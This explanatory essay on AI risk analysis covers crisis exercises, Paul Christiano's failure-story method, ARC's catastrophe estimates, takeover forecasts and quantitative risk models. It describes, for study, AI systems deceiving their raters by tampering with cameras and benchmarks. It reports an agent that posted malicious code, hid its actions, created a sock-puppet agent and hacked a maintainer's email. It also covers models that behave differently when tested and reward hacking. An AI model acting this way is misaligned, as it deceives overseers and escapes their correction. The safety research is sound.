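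Evidence relevant to the second expectation arrived within five weeks. On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* by Juelich (2026), who also co-wrote the paper. This suggests that weak safeguards are common among the leading products. However, a viable plan is some way short of an attack, and the plans included bombings, which fall outside the three areas Casper named.

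### Rehearsing the response

Governments have also held exercises. Leiden University's *Innovating terrorism with AI* (2024) describes a closed two-day "blue-sky" workshop that the university ran in The Hague in November 2024 with the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator and a terrorism research centre. The 26 experts, from eleven countries, discussed how terrorists might exploit AI. They came from universities, industry, law enforcement and policy.

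Participants in these discussions look for threats. In a crisis simulation, the organisers supply the threat, and participants act out the hours or days after it occurs. A simulation based on the 2017 scheduler, for example, would start when the shutdown task fails. The players would have to find out who is allowed to order the servers shut down, who has keys to the remote sites, and whether staff can still reach one another if the company's messaging runs on the same machines. They would learn about their own organisation even if no scheduler ever behaves that way.

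*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the general case for planning around what people can do in response. Governments mostly predict threats and then act, ranking them by likelihood and impact, and AI safety institutes test models for particular dangerous abilities before release. The paper objects that AI is hard to predict, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advances will come, abilities can appear abruptly, and systems fail in unexpected ways. A plan built for one predicted scenario may be useless in another.

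The paper instead proposes working out which response capabilities a wide range of scenarios would require. The ability to disconnect a large group of computers quickly would help against the scheduler and the escaped cyber weapon of 2017, and perhaps against the automated traders. A government could build that ability without deciding which of the three is most likely. The paper also says that no resource systematically matches plausible AI scenarios with the capabilities they require, so planners using the method have to do the matching themselves.

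Group exercises are limited because they depend on somebody still being able to respond. If a failure removes that ability, a rehearsal can at best show the players how early they would have had to act. Organisers may also be tempted to write a crisis the players can solve, since officials who lose badly in front of their colleagues may not come back.

### Choices for anyone running an exercise

The choice of participants limits which threats a group can find. Forty people who have read the same books will mostly list the same threats. The Hague workshop's mix of police, industry and academics is a reasonable way to address this. Juelich adds a source that most exercises lack, interviews from 2025 and 2026 in which former members of Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier. Few organisers can invite such people, but they can read the interviews. Variety can also make mistakes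 harder to catch, because if only one participant understands biology, nobody else can tell when that person is wrong.

Participants should write down their ideas before discussing them, as both Klein's procedure and the 2017 homework required. This takes almost no extra effort. Problems mostly arise afterwards, when an organiser edits the entries. Arizona State University's booklet combines several people's contributions into one text for each session, so a reader can't see how many people independently had the same idea or which odd suggestions were dropped. Choosing "winning" entries has a similar effect, because a gripping story may beat a more likely one. Keeping the original submissions solves most of these problems and also allows a rough estimate of how many threats everyone missed.

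Defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker has to describe one route, and may have spent weeks on it, while the defender has to understand the scenario, find a safeguard and check that it doesn't fail elsewhere. If a defence fails during an afternoon exercise, the defenders may only have needed more time. The organisers could send them the scenario a few weeks ahead, ask for a written answer, and let the attackers try to defeat it. But defenders with plenty of time and no budget limit will propose safeguards that nobody would pay for, so they should also have to estimate the cost.

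Finally, somebody has to write down the assumptions during the argument. The entry for the cyber weapon might be "works without outside communication; uses only the computers it has entered". With that entry in view, a blue team could have seen at once that watching for communication would not help much, and looked for another defence or challenged the assumption. Note-takers tend to record conclusions instead, because the organisers want those for the report. If the only record is "the blue team lost", a reader ten years later cannot tell whether the defence was bad or the attacker had been given powers that no real attacker has.

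## Testing a proposed safety technique with failure stories

Researchers can look for ways a safety technique could fail before anyone builds it. Paul Christiano has made this the core of his work. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes a routine that needs only pen and paper. He thinks of a way to train an AI system, then a story in which it goes badly wrong.

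### The loop

The failures he looks for are extreme. He calls an AI system *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it, so a system that is merely unhelpful doesn't count. Most ideas for avoiding this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. The routine goes roughly like this:

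1. Propose a training method.
2. Tell a plausible story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or in which it costs so much that developers who use it fall behind their rivals.
3. Add detail until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story holds, revise the method, or state a new assumption about the world that rules the story out. If it collapses, look for another one.

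His bar for "plausible" is low. A story counts until somebody shows that it could not happen, and it need not be likely.

A commenter on the post pointed out that programmers have automated a similar loop. Suppose they want a program x that behaves correctly on every input y:

find x such that, for all y, P(x, y)

Checking a program x against every input y may be infeasible. The software therefore picks a program, searches for a single input on which it fails, and adds that input to a list. It then finds a program that handles everything on the list, and repeats until the search finds no more failures. In Christiano's version, x is the training method and y is a way the world might be. Software can sometimes show that no failing input is left, but a researcher working by hand knows only that nobody has thought of one.

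### Pleasing the people who watch the video

Christiano's first example is an AI that observes the world through cameras and controls motors. Its developers train one part to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second part learns to predict the ratings. Once deployed, the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly. This is more ambitious than the RLHF behind chatbots, where people rate finished answers.

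In the failure story, the part that predicts the videos comes to model the world better than the raters understand it. Some plans gain influence through steps that no person could follow, and the AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show the raters a convincing fiction. The fiction can leave out the flaws that a real future would have, so it gets a higher rating and the search selects the plan that produces it, even though nobody told the AI to deceive anyone.

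Christiano then makes the story more concrete. Perhaps the developers wanted the AI to design a computing cluster. The AI changes some configuration files, which opens security holes nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance, so the cluster appears excellent. Any of these details might have exposed a contradiction in the story. For example, if no tampering could raise the measured performance, this version would have been impossible.

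A plan that nobody can understand is hard to picture, so another commenter replaced the raters with dim-witted goblins and gave them an AI as clever as a person. The goblins reward the AI for assembling furniture. It learns to switch off its cameras, drag in finished pieces from the office next door, and switch the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that it makes furniture by magic, and they keep replacing the furniture that goes missing from the office.

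In 2021 Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and perhaps a long way off. That was enough for him to conclude that human feedback alone could not handle the worst plausible case, and to look for a better technique.

### A story that contradicted itself

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan the raters missed. Christiano has a failure story for this too. A model trained on enormous amounts of video might predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, by a process too complicated to split into pieces for an assistant to check. The tampering could then happen where the assistants cannot detect it. Developers who refused to rely on such a model would lose to competitors who did.

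With his next candidate, *imitative generalisation*, the developers look for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions as the unreadable one that training would otherwise find. People could then use the readable model to work out whether someone had hacked a camera.

As a counterexample, Christiano imagined an AI that learns physics at the level of atoms and predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms. The video data is stored on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so the AI can predict the data by reading the simulated computer's memory. It never needs to learn which atoms make up a person or a camera. Adding that knowledge would make the model longer without improving its predictions, and the search penalises length. The search would therefore favour a model that predicts every pixel but is useless for finding out whether the camera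 shows what is really happening.

The story turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail while doing everything else. Christiano describes feeling temporary relief before he repaired the story. In the new version, the AI uses shortcuts for some parts of the world, as a real AI would have to, but those shortcuts could still be lower-level than human concepts or alien to people. This version raised the same difficulty and did not contradict anything he knew, so he went back to improving or replacing the method.

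The example shows why the third step matters. If he had stopped at the contradiction, he would have cleared the method because of a detail the argument did not need. But a sufficiently inventive critic can repair any story, and then no method would ever pass. One reader also couldn't see how the physics story led to egregious misalignment. This is a reasonable complaint, because the story explains why people would fail to notice tampering but takes the tampering itself from the earlier examples.

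### Working on paper first

Christiano has long argued against waiting for powerful systems to arrive. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reproduces his 2016 argument that developers might build general AI with methods much like existing ones, learn nothing that makes it easier to align, and still not know how to align it.

The 2021 post adds practical reasons for using failure stories. Thinking of one way a method could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use very simple or extreme cases, because the method is supposed to work in those too. A method that survives a wide range of stories also has a good chance of working on systems that nobody can yet describe.

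He put the chance of finding a technique with no known plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. Later in the post he defends the top of that range, attributing it largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science tend to yield either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. Another is that modern machine learning consists mostly of simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then worked at scale. He also feels that if he writes some code and it starts searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he has made an avoidable mistake. He expects software to hold up in the worst case, though he would not expect an engineer to design a bridge that does.

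A commenter compared AI to bridges for a different purpose, to show that most possible designs can fail while most real ones stand. Someone replied that the comparison needs somebody who can sketch a bridge that would stay up, and nobody can do the equivalent for advanced AI. Christiano's intuition has the same weakness. He may be right that the mistake is avoidable, but so far his view rests on a feeling about software in general.

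There are two ways to succeed. In the better one, researchers have a precise algorithm and spend some years failing to find a plausible story of how it would go wrong. They would then build and test it. In the other, they might combine their failure stories into a general account of why the problem could be impossible, ideally a simple case where misalignment seems inevitable. Christiano considers this a good consolation prize because it would show which extra assumptions any working technique needs. He doesn't expect a proof of safety either way.

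The loop has sometimes been slow. By about 2016, people had asked how raters who speak only one language could supervise a translation, a problem for the approach that uses AI assistants. Christiano recalls that until mid-2017 he thought something like that approach might work without too many big changes, but that by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had moved to applied work in the meantime, which explains some of the delay. He also says there were too many possibly broken parts to give each one the attention it deserved.

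### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the method but suspected that one story would defeat every technique. In this story, developers train a model for some task and fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule that works everywhere except in that circumstance, and when the circumstance arises, disaster follows. Since nobody can consider every circumstance, the story always seems plausible.

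Christiano replied that this is where he starts. He then asks what the rule is, what the circumstance is, and why the combination leads the AI to kill people. Some versions of the story turn out to be implausible. But he can't specify a model with billions of parameters, so after a limited number of questions he accepts the remaining versions as plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he didn't feel able to apply the method himself. This is a drawback, because other people can't easily check a verdict if only its author knows when to stop asking questions.

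A narrower version, from a commenter called Ofer, concerns any scheme that uses helper models. A helper has to be capable enough to be useful and weak enough that researchers can be sure it is safe, and perhaps no model is both. Ofer draws an analogy with evolution, which led from the first mammal, harmless but not useful, to humans, who are useful but potentially dangerous. Ofer admits that evolution was not a search for a creature that met both conditions, but developers don't know how to search for such a model either.

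Many readers also find the imagined models unrealistic, since no neural network simulates atoms or deduces everything from a list of axioms. Christiano expects powerful models to do messier versions of both. He knows of no safety technique that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning.

This reply is better at showing why a technique needs work than at showing that it would fail. A story in which Belrose and Pope's addition network only memorised its answers would also have sounded plausible, but the network learned to add because of how such networks happen to learn. Christiano deliberately leaves such luck out of his method, so it will sometimes reject techniques that would have worked.

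He conceded that there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theory succeeded, he expected practical work to take orders of magnitude more effort. Experiments would have to show, for instance, whether a safe method costs 1.01 times as much as an unsafe one or 101 times as much. They might also turn up failures nobody had imagined. He therefore wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at once, so "paper first" describes the order of steps for a single technique better than it describes the field.

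The researcher Wei Dai asked Christiano why the history of cryptography did not make him more pessimistic. Early cryptographers also told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. Even so, attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano had the impression that theorists could usually have described those attacks in advance, and that the people building the systems had other priorities. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through actual cases.

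The hardest objection to answer within the method is that a possible failure may be extremely unlikely. One commenter had designed an AI agent with safety interlocks, but could always construct a theoretical failure in which the agent wrongly predicted that an action that removes the interlocks would leave them untouched. The commenter proposed assuming that this risk was very low, checking the assumption with simulations and experiments, and discarding the story. Christiano's method allows explicit assumptions about the world, but in the post he drops a story only when it contradicts something. Elsewhere in the comments, he says the aim is to make the most plausible remaining failure less and less plausible. That works for improving a technique, but a developer who must soon choose between two imperfect techniques needs to know which is more likely to fail, and a failure story doesn't show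 that.

### From stories to estimates at ARC

Ben Pace, who later reviewed the 2021 post, saw the proposals in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as the next step after imitative generalisation. ARC, which Christiano still heads, is now trying to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal view, describes this more recent plan. Researchers would watch a model as it trains and record the structures that form inside it. From these they would estimate the rate of catastrophes, even if they had never seen one, and then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

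The estimate must never assume that behaviour nobody has examined resembles behaviour that somebody has. The staff member illustrates this with a problem about whole numbers up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Give each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. What is the average? Suppose that someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 550 even and 450 odd, for a total of 100. A pollster would divide by the numbers checked:

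100 / 1,000 = 0.1

ARC's estimator starts from the assumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another, so the unchecked numbers contribute zero:

100 / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000009

ARC is betting that if the starting assumption is wrong, it is wrong for a structural reason that researchers could find and add to the estimate.

The rule is so strict because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. A thousand good answers may therefore be weak evidence about the next one. The questions people ask the model have not been optimised to deceive anyone, so ARC is willing to learn about them from ordinary samples.

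The account never mentions the 2021 method, but one of its passages follows the pattern of a failure story. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. ARC responds by revising its safety technique to watch the weights as they form.

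Progress is uneven. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than trying random inputs, but the result is an average over randomly set weights, and trained weights are far from random. The staff member says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using the structure in trained networks. ARC has also spent little time lately on what the AI should be aligned to, including the old problem from the human-feedback story of how to reward an AI for making the world good rather than for making the user think it is good.

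### The human-feedback story beside the evidence

AI systems have since deceived people to finish a task. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an incident that Christiano described at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and it hacked the maintainer's email.

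As in the story, an AI arranged what a person saw. But the maintainer was in the agent's way and wasn't grading it, so this is a weaker example of gaming a grader than Field's account suggests. People also worked out what had happened, which they never do in the story.

In a closer match, Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). His remark is not a measurement, but Apollo Research and OpenAI found in a July 2026 experiment that training can push a model towards siding with its grader.

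Whether a model cheats and why it behaves well are separate questions. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by means its designers didn't intend, from *reward seeking*, in which it reasons about what would score well and acts on that. An AI that spins in circles for points in a boat-racing game is reward hacking without having any concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward seeking even though it has done nothing wrong. Christiano's story begins when the grader can no longer catch cheating. If that story is right, the coding model is more worrying, because it behaves well only while it could be caught.

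There is also evidence on the other side. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. This is compatible with the story, which requires an AI that understands the world better than its raters. Good behaviour from weaker models therefore can't refute the story, and people who find the story convincing should keep that in mind.

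### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano opened the first Hinton Lecture (on 9 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's 2026 page *AI alignment*) by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

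Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) had put the overall risk of losing control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He wrote that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested this was more than a theoretical possibility.

The two three-year figures are closer than they look, because the coin flip assumes full speed and the 15% allows for a slowdown. But if the risk at full speed is 50%, an overall risk of 15% means the chance of full speed is at most 30%, even if slowing down removes the danger entirely. In Toronto he said the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed development. He had probably become more worried since September, or was using the numbers loosely. He had warned in September that they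 did not come from a precise or stable model. Failure stories can't provide such a model, because they show how a takeover could happen but not how often it would.

His hopes have changed less. In 2021 he told a critic that much of his optimism came from the chance that "winging it" would work until early AI systems changed the situation. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his current view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will work out the rest. It is easy to tell a failure story about that plan. People would have to judge the AI systems' safety research by how convincing it looked, and the systems might understand the subject better than the judges. Christiano told the Toronto audience that developers should probably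 slow down immediately and stop training bigger, smarter models until they have the means to slow down later.

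## Choosing which scenarios deserve work

A failure story can show that a disaster is possible, but a team that has listed two hundred possible disasters and can fund only a few safeguards must choose which ones to address. Teams usually estimate how likely and how bad each scenario is, then multiply the two. For advanced AI, the likelihoods are so uncertain that different plausible estimates can reverse the ranking, and a well-told story makes people overestimate how likely a scenario is.

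### Ranking by the harm a safeguard would prevent

Suppose an AI company can afford one of three safeguards, which all cost the same. The figures are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage if it happens | Share the safeguard prevents | Expected damage prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters use the company's assistant to collect bank details | 50% | $10 million | 50% | $2.5 million |
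| An AI scheduler takes over the company's computers | 2% | $500 million | 80% | $8 million |
| Criminals steal a model and use it in a major attack | 0.1% | $50 billion | 10% | $5 million |

The theft accounts for most of the expected damage, at $50 million a year, compared with $10 million for the scheduler and $5 million for the fraud. But the company has no good way to prevent the theft, so the scheduler comes first. A ranking by likelihood and severity alone would have led the company to spend the money on the theft, where it would do little good.

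The amount of warning a company can expect affects when it should start work. Fraud will probably begin with a few small cases that the company can respond to, but thieves who copy a model may give no notice. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the first signs of trouble appear six months before the harm, the company has to start building eighteen months before those signs appear. A scenario with little warning can therefore deserve work before a higher-scoring one that could wait.

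### When likelihood is uncertain by a factor of a hundred

The company has records of fraud, so its 50% estimate is fairly reliable, but it has no such records for the theft. If its experts can agree only that the chance of theft is between 0.01% and 1% a year, the third safeguard is worth between $0.5 million and $50 million, and could rank anywhere from last to first. If the estimate for the scheduler is just as uncertain, at 0.2% to 20%, any of the six possible rankings could be right.

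Averaging the estimates produces a ranking, and the calculation is correct, but it favours the scenarios that people understand least. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible for the theft, the average is 0.37%, and its safeguard rises to first place at $18.5 million. Nearly all of that value comes from the highest estimate. Someone who wants money for a scenario can therefore raise its rank just by arguing that nobody can exclude a high probability.

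Some comparisons are reliable even when the likelihoods are uncertain. If every likelihood could be ten times too high or too low, a scenario that scores more than a hundred times as much as another still belongs above it. An error that multiplies every entry by the same amount, such as a wrong guess about how many people will have access to the models, doesn't change the order. The company also doesn't need to know a scenario's likelihood to compare two safeguards against it. A safeguard that prevents 30% of thefts is better than one that prevents 10% at the same price, however rare thefts are.

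*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios into broad bands of likelihood and severity, each of which can span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't produce a ranking when the uncertainty about one scenario covers several bands. It does at least make that uncertainty visible.

### Why detail convinces

The theft might happen in five steps. Criminals bribe an employee, the employee copies the model, the criminals get it running, they remove its safeguards, and they carry out the attack. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of

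0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds every step plausible may not notice that the whole story probably won't happen. Adding that the employee has gambling debts makes the bribe easier to believe, but if that detail is also 80% likely, the probability of the full story falls to 26%.

Psychologists call the underlying mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two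 correctly.

The experiments on forecasts are closer to threat lists. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the second scenario included the suspension and so could not be more likely. Students made the same mistake about a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America. Their average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

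Adding a motive has a similar effect, which matters for anyone writing about malevolent AI. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the possible findings by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above drug addiction. When the option added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. The added motive rules out revenge, self-defence and every other reason for the killing, so it can only make the statement less probable.

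Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated part of this research with 1,032 participants and found the fallacy again for Linda but not for a second character. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives made the error less common, and that it became much rarer when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three. The paper concludes that the fallacy may matter little in real economic decisions. A team that discusses its threat list may therefore do better than a student alone with a questionnaire. But each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, and so does someone who reads a finished scenario. Discussion helps less if nobody has the shorter version to compare it with. A simple precaution is to estimate the chance of the outcome alone before reading any story about how it happens.

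Christiano deliberately adds detail to his failure stories to expose contradictions. That detail will also make people overestimate how probable the stories are, so they should not go straight into a ranking.

### Other routes to the same harm

The opposite mistake is to reject a harm because one story about it is weak. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome as more likely when it follows from a chain of likely steps than when it can happen in many unlikely ways, even if the two are equally probable.

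Small risks add up, as with Shlegeris's hundred unlikely accidents. If there are ten independent ways to steal the model, each with a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 34%, slightly more than for the five-step story. If a critic proves one of the ten impossible, the total falls only to about 31%, but the critic may well conclude that the theft itself is far-fetched.

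To dismiss the harm, the critic would have to show that a step shared by all ten routes is impossible. For example, every thief may have to move a very large file out of the company's network. If that step is difficult but possible, it is the best place for a safeguard.

### Putting numbers on an attack

Risk analysts in the nuclear industry have long used *fault trees* for this kind of reasoning. They start from a harm and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several independent events is enough, they calculate the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from one.

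*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, adapts these methods to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the adapted method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities in one illustration, which the researchers cut down by asking what has happened before, what is plausible and where AI would help most.
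2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
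6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

A small example, again with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
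| Chance of getting in by a deceptive email | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of getting in through unpatched software | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of spreading through the network, once in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of locking the files, once spread | 80% | 80% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Either way in is enough, so without AI the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%. The attacker must then spread and lock the files, which makes the chance of success 0.145 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 5.8%. With 2,000 attempts a year, the expected damage is

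2,000 × 0.058 × $200,000 = $23.2 million

The same calculation with AI gives a success rate of about 11.5%, 3,000 attempts and about $69 million in damage. The damage roughly triples, although no single input more than doubles.

The model can also compare safeguards. An email filter that halves the success of AI-written emails would prevent about $27 million of that damage, while patching every piece of software would prevent about $12 million. The filter would still prevent more damage if the number of attackers were wrong by a factor of ten, because both savings would change in proportion.

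Estimating biological risks takes more guesswork. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI systems gave much more capable help to people with a science degree, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reached similar median estimates, but with high uncertainty.

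### Where the numbers go wrong

The estimates of how much AI helps are mostly opinions. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, then discuss them with the others and revise them. One expert apparently ignored the estimate without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI system was.

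For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five professional backgrounds as simulated experts. They tested these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

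In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The explanation from the simulated experts was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the original estimates and omitted some extreme values, which by itself lowers the average, so the fall may be partly an artifact of the method. Murray and colleagues suggest using their figures for comparisons and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Even comparisons need care, because the bias of the simulated experts may differ between scenarios.

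Multiplying also magnifies errors. If each of the four main quantities is too high by a factor of three, the result is 81 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a typical error of a factor of three in each quantity would become a factor of about nine in the result.

Multiplying the average chance of each step can cause an error just as large when the steps depend on one another. Suppose half of all targets are weak and half are strong, and an attack has five steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time against a weak target and 10% against a strong one. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5^5, or about 3%. But the whole attack succeeds about 59% of the time against a weak target and almost never against a strong one, so the true figure is about 30%. Murray and colleagues guard against this error by asking experts for the chance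 of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. This works if the experts picture the targets against which the earlier steps succeeded, which are mostly weak.

They leave other connections out. For example, more people may attempt an attack once it becomes easier, but the model doesn't link the two. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that modellers tend to stop there because someone would have to estimate the connection between every pair of quantities that might be related. Five quantities have 10 such pairs, and ten quantities have 45.

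Some errors make the total too low. Like checklists, the models leave out attacks that nobody has thought of, and they also leave out rare disasters far worse than the usual case. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many such models give a lower bound. A lower bound is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe. Two models can give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard helps most. However, the cyberattack models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve, and both assumptions push the total up.

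Published numbers are easier to check than the phrase "significantly higher". If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and damage stays flat, its makers have to explain why. Ransomware forecasts can be checked this way within a year or two, but forecasts of catastrophes mostly can't, because nobody has a record of catastrophes to check them against.

### Sceptics and concerned experts compare forecasts

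Discussion might settle how likely a catastrophe is if the calculations cannot. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were experts in the subject, recommended by the funder's staff and the effective altruism community. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

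The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, so the two still differed by a factor of about 170. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed, so the gap overstates the disagreement among people in general, but it shows that an uncertainty of a factor of a hundred is not an exaggeration.

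Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between them, roughly 20 percentage points, by about 1 point. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that such demonstrations would change their views more than theory would.

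Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in around 2045, while the sceptics expected this in around 2450. They gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, of a broader set of very bad outcomes occurring within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, which matters a great deal to someone deciding what to work on this year.

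The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, which seems a sensible defence against the conjunction fallacy. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's case began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. If five steps are each 80% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 33% if catastrophe needs all five, and 67% if survival does. The arithmetic cannot show which outcome needs every step to happen, and this may be much of what the two groups disagree about.

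More recent forecasts have not settled the matter. Christiano's September 2026 estimate of a 15% risk of losing control within three years is close to what the concerned group gave for existential catastrophe by 2100, though losing control is a broader outcome. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), three of whom were among the debate's organisers, forecasts a narrower risk together with the effect of safeguards, which is closer to what someone choosing between projects needs.

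### Film plots and general safeguards

Bruce Schneier has argued since 2005 that governments waste money defending against "movie-plot threats", vivid and specific attacks that a screenwriter might invent. Guarding against one plot helps only if the defender guesses right. If a city protects its underground trains and terrorists bomb a shopping centre instead, the money has achieved little. Schneier prefers spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is.

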